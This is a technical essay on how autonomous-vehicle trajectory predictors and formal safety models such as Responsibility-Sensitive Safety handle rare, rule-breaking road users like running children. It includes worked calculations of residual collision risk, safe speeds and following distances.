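Results from SAIL show how much harder abrupt movements are to predict. Rao and colleagues sorted the road users in nuScenes by how they moved and by collision risk, based on how soon two road users would collide if they kept moving as they were. They compared SAIL with Q-EANet, an earlier predictor. The table gives the best-of-K final error in metres, six seconds ahead.

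| Cases | Q-EANet | SAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Normal movement | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Abrupt acceleration | 1.14 | 1.01 |
| Abrupt deceleration | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| Sharp turn | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| Abrupt lane change | 1.64 | 1.41 |
| The 1% with the highest collision risk | 1.65 | 1.50 |
| All cases | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Training for rare cases lowers SAIL's error in every row but barely narrows the gap between normal and abrupt movement. SAIL's error is still about 80% larger for abrupt lane changes than for normal movement, compared with 84% for Q-EANet.

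These errors are small partly because the predictor gets many attempts. Rao and colleagues set SAIL to produce 25 paths, which is probably why its error over all cases is only 0.88 metres here, compared with 2.42 metres when it produces five.

An average over all cases also hides how bad the worst ones are. Rao and colleagues ranked each model's own predictions by final error and looked at the worst 1%. With five predicted paths, SAIL's mean final error in this group was 17.21 metres, about seven times its overall average. The model with the lowest average displacement error, a version of the MTR predictor, had a final error of 21.69 metres in its worst 1%. Q-EANet had a slightly higher average displacement error than MTR but a lower final error in its worst 1%, at 18.78 metres. Choosing a predictor by its average score can therefore mean choosing one with larger errors in its worst cases.

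SAIL's training method estimates how difficult, dangerous and abrupt each case is. It groups similar cases in the network's internal representation and puts extra weight on those that are hard for the network to place. The estimates appear to help, since the network's final error in the hardest 1% of two-second predictions rose from 1.58 to 2.10 metres when Rao and colleagues did not train it to produce them.

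SAIL cut the final error in the hardest 1% of cases by 28.8% compared with the next-best method, but its extra attention to hard cases made it slightly less accurate on easy ones. In the easiest 95% of cases, its average displacement error was 0.16 metres, while the best competitor achieved 0.14. That trade-off seems reasonable, but a developer who ranks models by ordinary cases would place SAIL below that competitor.

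It is less clear that better predictions in hard cases make the vehicle safer, because most cases that are hard to predict are not dangerous. Rao and colleagues compared the 5% of cases with the largest prediction error with the 5% at the highest collision risk. Of the cases in either group, only 1.4% were in both. They take this low overlap, which shrinks as the groups get smaller, as a sign that the two measures capture different things at the extremes. But by the same measure, two groups of 5% chosen at random would overlap by about 2.6%, and their overlap would also shrink as the groups got smaller. On these figures, prediction error is almost no help in identifying dangerous cases.

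SAIL's categories also describe motion without regard to whether it is legal. A driver who runs a red light at a steady 50 km/h counts as normal, and a predictor that extends the car's current motion would predict the path correctly. One that relies on the map and the signal might predict that the car will stop.

### Children and older people

Some people are rare in the data without doing anything unusual. *Mitigating Out-of-distribution Challenges in Connected Vehicle-Infrastructure-Pedestrian Systems for Promoting Pedestrian Safety* (Xu and Wang, 2025) tests whether predictors do worse for children and older adults. It uses three datasets filmed from cars: JAAD (mostly from Ukraine), PIE (Toronto) and TITAN (Tokyo). Children under 15 make up 0.9% of the pedestrians in PIE, or about 17 people, and 1.4% in TITAN. Xu and Wang suggest that many children were at school during filming, and that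 annotators may label distant or unclear figures as adults.

The predictors used half a second of observations of each pedestrian to forecast the next 1.5 seconds. For BiTraP-D, which predicts a single path, the mean squared error for children was 23% higher than for adults in the JAAD dataset, 217% higher in PIE and 25% higher in TITAN. SGNet, another single-path predictor, had errors in PIE that were 254% higher for children and 42% higher for adults aged 65 or over.

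The figures for children are less certain than they look. Squaring the errors exaggerates differences, so a squared error 217% larger corresponds to a typical error about 78% larger. The predictors also forecast a box in the camera image rather than a position on the road, so the same mistake counts for more when the pedestrian is close to the camera. The data include so few children that a few very large errors can dominate the mean, and many of the differences between children and adults were not statistically significant.

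The evidence about older adults is stronger in two of the datasets, PIE and TITAN, where the differences were highly significant. However, Xu and Wang cut each person's movement into overlapping pieces, which are not independent, so a standard significance test overstates the strength of the evidence. In JAAD, all three predictors did better for older people than for other adults, even after retraining on only the pedestrians with age labels. Xu and Wang attribute this to chance and the way the data were sampled. They write in their summary that the models predict children and older adults less accurately, but the JAAD results do not fit the claim about older adults.

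The third predictor, BiTraP-NP, produces 20 paths and is scored only on the best one. In JAAD, its error was highest for adults. Xu and Wang point out that in real driving no one can choose the best of 20 paths afterwards, so this score may hide differences between age groups that would matter on the road.

### Models that reason in language

Large language models might reduce the need for examples of each rare behaviour. The huge amounts of text they are trained on probably include descriptions of drunk drivers and of children running after balls, even if no driving dataset contains enough examples. Dai and colleagues argue that this general knowledge helps the models generalise to rare situations, and that the models can also explain a prediction in words. The problems that Dai and colleagues say remain include slow computation, scarce data and robustness in real traffic.

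The argument is plausible, but the same knowledge can increase the bias towards legal behaviour. Dai and colleagues describe a general design in which the model reasons step by step under physical constraints and traffic rules, such as the rule that drivers yield to pedestrians at crosswalks. If the system treats that rule as a fact about what the driver will do, it will predict yielding more confidently than a network trained only on how often drivers yield. It could do better than existing predictors if it treats the rule as something people sometimes break.

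A model can generate a sensible explanation of why a cyclist might run a red light and still mispredict where the cyclist will be two seconds later. A useful test would compare language-based and ordinary predictors on the same recorded violations, allowing each the same number of predicted paths. It would also check that the language-based predictor doesn't predict violations everywhere.

### People as particles

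Expert-built models don't need thousands of recordings, so the rarity of a behaviour in the data matters less to them. They can still exclude it by assumption. The social-force model, which Dai and colleagues call the dominant physics-based approach for pedestrians, treats a person as a particle. The destination pulls the person forward, while obstacles, vehicles and other people push them away. In its usual form, a person's velocity $\mathbf v$ changes according to

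$$\frac{d\mathbf v}{dt} = \frac{v_0\mathbf e - \mathbf v}{\tau} + \sum_i \mathbf f_i$$

Here $v_0$ is the preferred walking speed, $\mathbf e$ is the direction of the destination, $\tau$ is the time the person takes to adjust, and $\mathbf f_i$ is the push from object $i$.

Suppose a pedestrian has a preferred speed of 1.4 m/s and an adjustment time of 0.5 seconds. When she stands still, her destination pulls her forward at 2.8 m/s². If a stopped car directly in her way pushes her back at $10e^{-d/2}$ m/s², where $d$ is the distance in metres, the two forces balance at about 2.5 metres, and she stops there. If the car creeps forward, the force pushes her backwards.

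In the basic model, the car pushes the pedestrian away whether or not she has seen it. A pedestrian looking at her phone therefore reacts like one watching the traffic, and the model makes it almost impossible for her to step out in front of a slow car. An engineer could represent someone running for a bus by raising the preferred speed. Representing inattention requires weakening or removing the push from the car, but the model includes no basis for doing this for one person and not another.

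The model also needs a destination, and if it places that destination further along the pavement, no force pulls the person into the road. Dai and colleagues add that it returns a single path with no measure of uncertainty, and that engineers have to tune it for each environment. They also describe hybrid systems in which a social-force or game-theoretic model overrides a network's output when that output looks implausible. The override can remove real mistakes, but also correct predictions that someone is about to do something strange.

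### Rational people and fixed limits

Other models start from a person's goal and assume that the person chooses a good way to reach it. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (Camara, Bellotto and colleagues, 2020) surveys models that predict a path by minimising a cost function of travel time, speed and acceleration. Some infer this function from recorded walks, so gaps in the recordings affect them too. Many treat the destination as known, although in traffic it rarely is. One model explicitly assumes that pedestrians behave rationally.

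That assumption is strong when applied to an encounter with a car. Suppose crossing now saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and she considers being hit as bad as waiting 100,000 seconds, or a little over a day. She will cross only if she thinks the chance of being hit is below about one in 10,000. Most people would consider being hit far worse than that, so their threshold would be even lower. A rational pedestrian therefore never steps in front of a car that clearly can't stop.

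In game-theoretic models, the driver also chooses, and each person's best choice depends on the other's. Camara and colleagues consider these models useful when people compete for the same space, such as a narrow passage, although in 2020 they judged that such models for pedestrians and vehicles were still at an early stage. If both people go, they collide, so each wants to go only if the other waits. Once the car is too close to stop, waiting is the pedestrian's only sensible choice, so the model predicts that she will wait.

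That prediction is wrong for someone who hasn't seen the car, has misjudged its speed or is too drunk to care. In Tempe, it would have implied that a pedestrian would not walk into the path of an SUV travelling at 45 mph. Noisily rational models relax the assumption by treating choices against a person's own interests as unlikely rather than impossible, but they don't explain when people stop being careful.

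Hand-set limits can exclude some behaviour completely. If an engineer caps walking speed at 2 m/s, the model allows a pedestrian to move at most 4 metres in two seconds, but a child running at 4 m/s covers 8. The 1.47 m/s² limit in the mode-collapse study suits comfortable driving. A car travelling at 10 m/s needs 34 metres to stop at that rate, but only about 7 metres in an emergency stop at 7 m/s². A planner that assumed the car ahead would never brake harder than the comfortable limit could follow it much too closely.

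Even the equations of motion can rule something out. Camara and colleagues describe a model that treats a walking person like a unicycle, which moves in the direction it faces and has to turn before it can go elsewhere:

$$\dot x = u_1\cos\theta,\qquad \dot y = u_1\sin\theta,\qquad \dot\theta = u_2$$

Here $u_1$ is the forward speed and $u_2$ is the rate of turning. The model reproduces the smooth curves of ordinary walking well, but it doesn't include sideways speed, so a simulated pedestrian facing along the pavement can't sidestep off the kerb to get around a group.

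Definitions can also leave people out. Camara and colleagues define pedestrians as people who walk under their own power, which excludes anyone in a wheelchair or on a skateboard. That is reasonable for a survey of walking models, but vehicles will meet these people on the same crosswalks. According to research that Xu and Wang cite, pedestrians using wheelchairs are 36% more likely than other pedestrians to be killed by a vehicle.

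Expert-built models don't have to be this narrow. Camara and colleagues also describe one that uses features of the surroundings to predict hazardous behaviour, in particular crossing where it is not allowed. An expert can add a violation to a model without waiting for data, but only if someone has thought of that violation.

### A driver model that stops assuming compliance

An expert-built model can also assume at first that people will follow the rules, then drop that assumption when someone breaks one. Schumann and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Waymo built such a model to reproduce how human drivers avoid collisions. They based it on active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent acts to keep what it observes close to what it expects and prefers.

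The simulated driver repeatedly generates possible futures for the other vehicle. Physics limits which futures are possible, and traffic norms make some more likely than others. The model lowers a future's probability only if the other vehicle complies less with a norm in that future than it does now. It therefore predicts that an oncoming car in its own lane will probably stay there. But once the car has crossed the line, driving on the wrong side no longer lowers a future's probability, so futures in which the car continues across become much more common in the forecast.

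The simulated driver responds with a delay because it makes a new plan only when accumulated evidence that its current plan is going badly reaches a threshold. The researchers set the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour when a car ahead brakes suddenly and when an oncoming car enters the driver's lane. They then tested the model without further changes at an intersection where another car turns right on red into the driver's path without giving way.

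In the harder version of the intersection test, the other car turns without stopping. Both the model and the people in an earlier driving-simulator study often crashed. When Schumann and colleagues removed the expectation that others follow norms, the model no longer assumed that the other car would give way, so it reacted sooner and avoided the crash almost every time.

Results were more mixed for the oncoming car. In one version, the car headed straight for the driver at a shallow angle. Most human participants crashed, and the full model crashed in 82.3% of runs. The model crashed less often without the expectation that people obey norms. In another version, the car only partly entered the lane, and removing the expectation caused more crashes because the model swerved the wrong way more often. Without the expectation, the model also reacted slightly later to oncoming cars, since it often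 predicted that they would drive off the road before reaching it. Expecting people to obey norms can therefore help even when someone is breaking one, because a driver who has drifted out of lane often comes back.

The norm expectation was only one cause of the crashes. Letting the model evaluate ten times as many plans reduced its crash rate in the head-on version from 82.3% to 51.6%. Removing the random variation from its forecasts prevented all crashes at the intersection and with the oncoming car, although the researchers note that the resulting confident swerving could be dangerous if the oncoming driver turned back. The tests involved only one other vehicle, which never reacted to the driver, and the researchers programmed the relevant norms separately for each situation.

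### The case for expecting normal behaviour

The bias towards normal behaviour is defensible because driving would be impractical without it. On a two-lane road, an oncoming car may pass with only 2 metres to spare. If it swerved with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², it would cover those 2 metres in about 1.15 seconds. In that time, two cars each travelling at 20 m/s would get 46 metres closer. A driver who planned for every physically possible swerve would have to slow down or pull aside for every oncoming car.

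Schumann and colleagues found that without the expectation that others follow norms, their own model became unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic, where no conflict existed. They consider preventing this excess caution the expectation's most important effect, ahead of its influence on any of the emergencies they tested. The mode-collapse study also supports relying on normal behaviour most of the time, because extending each vehicle's current motion gave the right order from the start in 78% of the pairs.

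This defence justifies treating violations as unlikely, but not leaving them out of the forecast. The active-inference model can always generate a future in which someone breaks a rule, so it can switch to that forecast when a violation happens. A network whose six predicted paths all follow the mapped lanes has no such path to switch to. It may correct its forecast as the car moves further from those paths, but only if the training data or the design allow paths outside the lanes.

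Human drivers also expect others to give way, but that is a weaker argument for building the expectation into an automated vehicle. Schumann and colleagues wanted to reproduce human behaviour, including its failures, and this expectation contributed to crashes for both people and the model. An automated vehicle that copied it exactly could drive as fluently as a human but would also have some of the same crashes.

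The risk added by this expectation depends on how much time remains once the violation becomes visible. The pedestrian in Tempe was detectable for 5.6 seconds, long enough for the SUV to stop if the software had recognised that she was crossing. In one of the simulated intersection crashes, the driver model made its first new plan only 1.8 seconds before impact. By then, braking could not have prevented the crash, but a sharper swerve would have.

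## How the behaviours considered limit what can be guaranteed

A learned predictor can leave out a rare violation without anyone deciding that it should. In a safety proof, engineers have to make that decision openly. They define a behaviour set, which contains all the movements of other road users that they will consider, and show that the vehicle avoids a collision whichever of them occurs. The proof doesn't apply to movements outside the set.

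### What a perfect proof leaves out

Let $B$ be the behaviour set. A proof of this kind gives a conditional guarantee:

$$\text{for every behaviour } \beta \in B:\ \text{the vehicle's plan avoids a collision when others do } \beta$$

A proof that holds for every behaviour in $B$ is stronger than any test because it covers endless variations in speed and timing, including ones nobody has recorded. But it includes no estimate of how likely people are to stay within $B$.

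Call each occasion on which another road user could come into conflict with the vehicle an encounter. The probability of a collision in one encounter is then the sum of two terms:

$$P(\text{collision}) = P(\text{collision}\mid \text{in } B)\,P(\text{in } B) + P(\text{collision}\mid \text{outside } B)\,P(\text{outside } B)$$

A perfect proof makes the first term zero if the sensors and brakes work as the proof assumes. It doesn't change the second term, which depends on the out-of-set rate, $P(\text{outside } B)$. This rate is the share of encounters in which someone does something the proof doesn't cover.

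Suppose the out-of-set rate is 1 in 10,000 and the vehicle collides in 5% of those cases. The remaining risk is

$$0.0001 \times 0.05 = 0.000005$$

or five collisions per million encounters. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles with 100 encounters each per day would have a collision about every two days, even though the proof contains no mistake.

Engineers can lower this figure by adding behaviours to the set or by improving how the vehicle handles behaviour outside it. Halving the 5% lowers the figure as much as halving the out-of-set rate.

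ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on hazards that arise without any part failing, includes a similar calculation. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the calculation multiplies how often a triggering condition occurs by the probability that the system then behaves hazardously. A developer can measure the two factors separately, using recordings of ordinary traffic to estimate how often people leave the behaviour set, and track tests or simulations to estimate how often the vehicle then crashes.

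The accuracy of the result depends on how closely the track tests match real out-of-set cases. If the tests use an adult walking slowly, while most real cases involve running children, the measured 5% will be too low.

Both factors also vary with place and time of day. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) estimates the likelihood of a fatal accident from road hazards and from imperfect perception and safety monitors. It extends an earlier version of the model from a single operating condition to several. A safety case also needs to treat operating conditions separately, because an out-of-set rate averaged over a whole city would understate the danger outside a school at closing time.

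### How many encounters it takes to know the rate

Even if a developer observes $n$ encounters and nobody leaves the behaviour set, the out-of-set rate may not be zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the encounters are independent, the probability of seeing no such case is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

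Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters involve behaviour outside the set takes about 30,000 encounters in which everyone stays within it. A single exception in $n$ encounters raises the upper bound on the rate to about $4.7/n$. If the goal is at most one collision per 100 million encounters, and the vehicle crashes in 5% of encounters with behaviour outside the set, the developer needs about 15 million encounters without an exception.

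Encounters are rarely independent. People filmed at one intersection share a road layout and signal timing, so 30,000 crossings there provide less information than 30,000 spread over a city. A set of behaviours that excludes ordinary violations will also fail such a test almost immediately. Even with corrected signal data, the red-light running rate in Waymo's recordings was 2.9%, 290 times the out-of-set rate in the example.

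Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, use similar arithmetic to argue against judging vehicles by the distance they have driven. They suggest society would want at most one death per billion hours of driving, a thousand times fewer than with human drivers. Confirming that would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the developer would have to start again after changing the planning software. They propose a mathematical proof instead.

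A proof avoids the need to test the planning software over billions of miles, but someone still has to measure how often the proof's assumptions about road users fail. This out-of-set rate is somewhat easier to measure because it describes how people behave rather than how the software does. A developer can therefore keep using old measurements after a software update, unless the update changes how people behave around the vehicle.

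### A pedestrian three metres from the car's path

The behaviour set also determines how fast a vehicle can go. Suppose a pedestrian stands 3 metres to the side of a car's path. If she starts moving towards the path, she reaches it after $t_p$ seconds. The car needs $t_r = 0.5$ seconds to react and then brakes at $b = 6$ m/s².

The front of the car can't hit her if the car stops before the point where she crosses, or if it passes that point before she gets there. Stopping from speed $v$ takes a distance of $vt_r + v^2/2b$. If the car doesn't brake, it covers $vt_p$ before she arrives. One of the two options is always available if the stopping distance is no longer than the distance covered:

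$$vt_r + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le vt_p \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \le 2b\,(t_p - t_r)$$

This calculation ignores steering and the possibility that she runs into the side of the car. The speed limit it gives depends heavily on how quickly she might move:

| Assumed movement | Time to reach the path | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Walker accelerating at 0.6 m/s² | 3.16 s | 115 km/h |
| Runner accelerating at 2 m/s² | 1.73 s | 53 km/h |
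| Child accelerating at 3 m/s² up to 4 m/s | 1.42 s | 40 km/h |

An engineer who considers only walkers can prove that a car is safe at 50 km/h, with plenty of margin. If the engineer also considers a running child, the same car can't be proved safe at that speed, because it needs 23.0 metres to stop but covers only 19.7 metres before the child reaches its path. If the child starts running when the car is between 19.7 and 23.0 metres away, the car can neither stop in time nor get past first.

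The car then can't avoid hitting the child if the child freezes in its path, and a guarantee would have to allow for that. A child who keeps running at 4 m/s would clear a path 2 metres wide in another half second. A braking car would miss that child if it had been more than about 20.6 metres away at the start. Braking still helps when it can't prevent the collision, because it reduces the impact speed to 23 km/h or less.

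Whether 50 km/h is provably safe depends on whether the assumed acceleration is 2 or 3 m/s², and neither value is obviously right. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use 2 m/s² in an example about pedestrians and mention an estimate of 3.09 m/s² for the sprinter Usain Bolt. That estimate is presumably an average over a longer stretch, since sprinters accelerate harder than that at the start, so it doesn't rule out 3 m/s² for a child's first few steps.

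### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a well-known set of formulas that fixes such assumptions in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and automated-driving technology. They started from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. From it they drew five rules:

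1. Leave enough room to stop behind the car in front.
2. Don't move into another driver's path without leaving a safe gap.
3. Don't insist on priority when someone else fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where people or vehicles could be hidden from view.
5. Prevent a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

With RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes a crash and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others. They don't aim to rule out every crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on every side, can't escape if one of them swerves into it. A car can avoid such positions only by staying parked. A car that meets their aim can still hit someone whose mistake was too large or too sudden.

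The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. Let $v_r$ be the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the car in front. The rear car has a response time $\rho$, during which it may accelerate by up to $a$. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ at most. The minimum distance is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

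The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, where it is accelerating when the car in front starts to brake. The last term is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$ m/s², $b_{\min} = 6$ m/s² and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s². The rear car needs 47 metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so the formula gives a minimum distance of 22 metres. If the rear car keeps exactly this distance but the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the front car stops in 20 metres and the rear car is 5 metres short. In the worst case, the rear car hits the front car at about 28 km/h.

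The proof that the distance is sufficient is by induction. A car begins at a safe distance from the car in front. If the gap becomes too small, the car has $\rho$ seconds to react and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula ensures that no collision happens during that time. The car is then back in a safe state, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small.

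Because the proof treats each pair of vehicles separately, a car can work out how hard it has to brake for each nearby vehicle and apply the strictest result, which keeps the calculation fast. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add similar rules for sideways distance and intersections, and prove that no collisions would happen if everyone followed all the rules.

For pedestrians, the assumptions depend on who has priority. Someone standing on a residential street could set off in any direction, so the car has to stay outside a circle around that person. With a delay of half a second and 2 m/s² for both acceleration and braking, the circle has a radius of 50 centimetres. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red crosswalk signal, the car may assume she will stay on the pavement and can drive past at normal speed.

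Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car must brake for a pedestrian who steps out while it can still stop, even if the car has priority. RSS would have required the SUV in Tempe to brake, since radar detected the pedestrian while there was still ample room to stop. But if a pedestrian steps out when the car is already too close to stop, the car isn't responsible under RSS for hitting them. On a road where cars have priority, a car could therefore hit a running child at 50 km/h and still have complied with RSS throughout.

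### Objections to RSS and its defenders' replies

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that the RSS distance formula compares only where the two cars come to rest. If the rear car has much better brakes, the two can collide before they stop. The paper came from a joint project with Intel, which owned Mobileye and funded the research.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s and the front car brakes at 4 m/s². The rear car holds its speed for one second, then brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car needs 45 metres to stop and the front car needs 50, so the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But the rear car gains 2 metres on the front car during its response time and another 2 metres before their speeds match, so it needs a gap of 4 metres. Koopman and colleagues add a term that covers this case. The original proof is correct under its assumption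 that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car.

Other papers question the step from avoiding collisions to avoiding blame. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, argues only informally that a car meets the responsibility principles, because nobody has defined those principles formally. RSS assigns responsibility based on what each car did after the situation became dangerous. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) considers cars that receive information about each other with a delay. The two cars in a crash may then identify different moments as the start of the danger, which could change who is responsible, and it isn't obvious that such a moment always exists.

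A more practical objection is that real events can break the assumptions even when nobody drives badly. Koopman and colleagues give several examples:

- The car in front hits a boulder that has just fallen onto the road, and stops faster than any brakes could stop it.
- The car in front swerves to reveal a much slower one that is already too close.
- A puddle wets the rear car's brakes and weakens them.
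- The front car brakes on a cleared strip of a snowy road, while the rear car's tyres are slightly to one side, on ice.

In each of these cases, the rear car can keep the required distance and still crash. Under the risk split, the event falls outside the set of behaviours considered.

Jack Weast, who had also worked on the critical study, replied for Intel in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020). He accepts that the guarantee is limited and argues that it has to be. A car that guaranteed never to hit the one in front would have to assume that every car ahead could brake like a race car. It would leave very long gaps, slow down traffic and annoy other drivers. He argues that a car should assume the worst behaviour that is reasonable and foreseeable, and that the assumed values should reflect local driving habits.

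Weast also points to the fifth rule for cases outside the assumptions. If the car in front brakes harder than expected, the rear car must still try to escape, for example by changing lane. This is sensible and could reduce the 5% in the earlier example. But the rule applies only when an escape exists, and the car looks for one on the assumption that the other vehicle will carry on as it is. The fifth rule therefore lowers the risk outside the set by an unknown amount but doesn't extend the proof.

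Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if the front car brakes harder than $b_{\max}$. They want regulators to set the model's parameter values, because each one defines what a driver may assume about others. The IEEE 2846 standard now covers which kinds of assumption such models should include. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* presents RSS as a starting point for public debate about safety. Regulation would settle who is responsible for choosing the values, but it wouldn't make people stay within them. If a regulator sets $b_{\max}$ at 8 m/s² and one driver in a thousand brakes harder in an emergency, the proof doesn't cover that driver.

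There is less evidence from real traffic for pedestrians than for cars. *Vulnerable Road Users in Structured Environments with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2021) notes that research had mostly dealt with vehicles on normal roads and still lacked an analysis for pedestrians. In *Pedestrian Safety in an Automated Driving Environment* (2023), Wang, Ye and colleagues tuned the RSS values using nearly 400 conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians from 8,000 recorded trips in Shanghai. They rebuilt the crossing conflicts in simulation and replaced each human-driven vehicle with one that followed RSS. The RSS vehicles were safer than both the human drivers and a standard emergency braking system.

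That is good evidence that RSS can help in ordinary conflicts, but 400 conflicts are too few to provide much information about unusual pedestrians. Even if every pedestrian had stayed within the assumed limits, the $3/n$ bound would show only that the out-of-set rate in such conflicts was below 0.75%. A recording also cannot show how a pedestrian would have responded to a vehicle that drove differently.

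Researchers also use RSS to judge crashes in simulation. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns responsibility by replaying a simulated conflict with the tested car replaced by a reference driver, a model of how a competent driver would respond. It uses RSS only as an additional check. Its main reference driver varies how hard it brakes, which is closer to how people brake than a rule that treats every situation as safe or unsafe.

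### When the set is too wide

Adding behaviours to the set lowers the out-of-set rate, but each addition makes the car more cautious. In the earlier example, the car keeps 22 metres behind a leader that can brake at 8 m/s². If it assumed that the leader could stop instantly, it would have to keep 47 metres behind. Other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long, and the car would have to slow down each time to restore it.

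Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe following distance for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) under different braking limits. If the leader can brake at 0.7 to 1 g and the follower at 0.6 to 1 g (1 g is about 9.8 m/s²), both fairly hard, the follower needs 40.5 metres. If the follower is on ice and the leader has excellent grip, the follower needs 727 metres. A car that had to be safe in every combination would have to keep that distance even on a dry road.

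Pedestrians cause more difficulty because they can stand close to the road. If a child is 1 metre from the car's path instead of 3, the child can reach it in 0.82 seconds, and the highest safe speed falls from 40 to about 14 km/h. At less than about 38 centimetres, the child can step into the path before the car has begun to brake, so no speed above zero is safe. A planner that also has to allow for people it can't see must assume that every parked car could be hiding such a child. Koopman and colleagues write that treating every parked car this way would mean "gridlock 24 hours a day".

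Excessive caution can also create danger. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts discuss an automated vehicle that stays behind another vehicle instead of overtaking. Waiting may carry little risk at first but become less safe as the surrounding traffic changes. A proof that covers only the automated vehicle's own collisions leaves out crashes between other drivers trying to get around it.

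RSS deals with hidden people by excluding some of what they might do. In one example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a child is behind a parked car, and the vehicle is allowed to assume that the child won't jump out into its path. This keeps traffic moving, but it excludes one of the cases that drivers worry about most. The vehicle has to respond once the child becomes visible, although by then it may be too late to avoid a collision.

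Koopman and colleagues would instead change the assumptions with the situation. They divide the conditions in which a vehicle may operate into many small regions, each with its own limits on grip, braking and likely events. Engineers prove safety separately for each region, and the vehicle switches between regions as conditions change. For a street at midnight, engineers might assume that a hidden child is unlikely. The vehicle would drive more cautiously with children nearby, and would slow to a very low speed if a ball rolled into the road.

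This is closer to how good drivers behave, and it allows short gaps on dry roads without ignoring ice. But the vehicle can choose the wrong region, for example when a child runs out at midnight or without a ball. Koopman and colleagues recognise that the method may seem only to move the uncertainty elsewhere. They argue that it is useful to separate what engineers can prove from what the vehicle has to estimate, but they leave the mathematics of switching between regions for later work.

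### Weighing unlikely behaviour by its risk

A planner can also keep unlikely behaviour in its calculations and give it less weight. For example, it can treat a child running out from behind a parked car as possible but unlikely, instead of ruling it out or assuming it will happen. Some designs combine this with a formal model. Slides by Gassmann, Dey and colleagues (2022), *Handling residual risk in traffic situations with occluded road users*, describe an Intel Labs project that uses RSS to monitor the planner and adds safety layers that respond to risk.

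*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) shows how the weighting can work. A rulebook is a list of prioritised rules, each with a score for how badly a plan breaks it. Because the planner doesn't know what other people will do, each plan has a range of possible scores for each rule. A risk measure turns that range into one number, and the rule counts as broken only if the number exceeds a set limit.

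In her example, a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) along a two-lane road, with a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. She considers four possible situations:

- With probability 0.98, nobody enters the road.
- With probability 0.001, someone enters it whatever the car does, for example a distracted person or someone who trips.
- With probability 0.009, someone takes any slowing down as a sign that the car is yielding, and crosses.
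- With probability 0.01, someone crosses only if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s².

The most important rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians, and its score is the square of the speed at impact. Keeping to the lane comes second, followed by not holding up traffic and passenger comfort, which have no ranking between them. The car has four options:

| Car's action | Chance that someone enters the road | Collision score if they do | Average collision score | Effect on other rules |
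|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going at 15 m/s | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow down at 1 m/s² | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Slight delay |
| Brake at 4.5 m/s² to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | Long delay, discomfort |
| Move 1 metre sideways at 15 m/s | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | Lane deviation |

Slowing down gently has the highest average collision score, although it looks cautious. It reduces impact speed only slightly, from 15 to about 13 m/s, but makes it ten times as likely that a pedestrian steps out. A planner that treated pedestrians as unaffected by the car would miss this.

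Which action is best depends on the risk measure. One common choice is value at risk, the smallest score that the plan stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha = \min\{d : P(\text{score} \le d) \ge \alpha\}$$

If the car keeps going, its collision score is zero with probability 0.999. With $\alpha = 0.999$, the value at risk is therefore zero, so continuing breaks no rule. This choice of $\alpha$ allows any plan whose probability of a collision is at most 0.001, which is exactly the probability of the erratic pedestrian.

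A small change in the estimate can reverse the decision. If the erratic case has a probability of 0.0011 instead of 0.001, the score is zero with probability 0.9989, which is below $\alpha$. The value at risk then jumps from 0 to 225. If the limit is zero, the car can no longer continue and has to stop or move sideways, depending on how much lane deviation the rulebook allows. Distinguishing 0.001 from 0.0011 with a standard error of half the difference would take around 400,000 comparable encounters.

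Conditional value at risk, which averages the scores in the worst cases, changes more smoothly. For the worst 1% of cases, keeping going scores 22.5, and raising the erratic probability to 0.0011 increases the score only to 24.75. But the planner still needs a limit on acceptable scores, and a limit of 24 would again reverse the decision. A worst-case measure doesn't use probabilities. It rates slowing down as better than keeping going, because 175 is less than 225, even though slowing down makes a collision ten times as likely.

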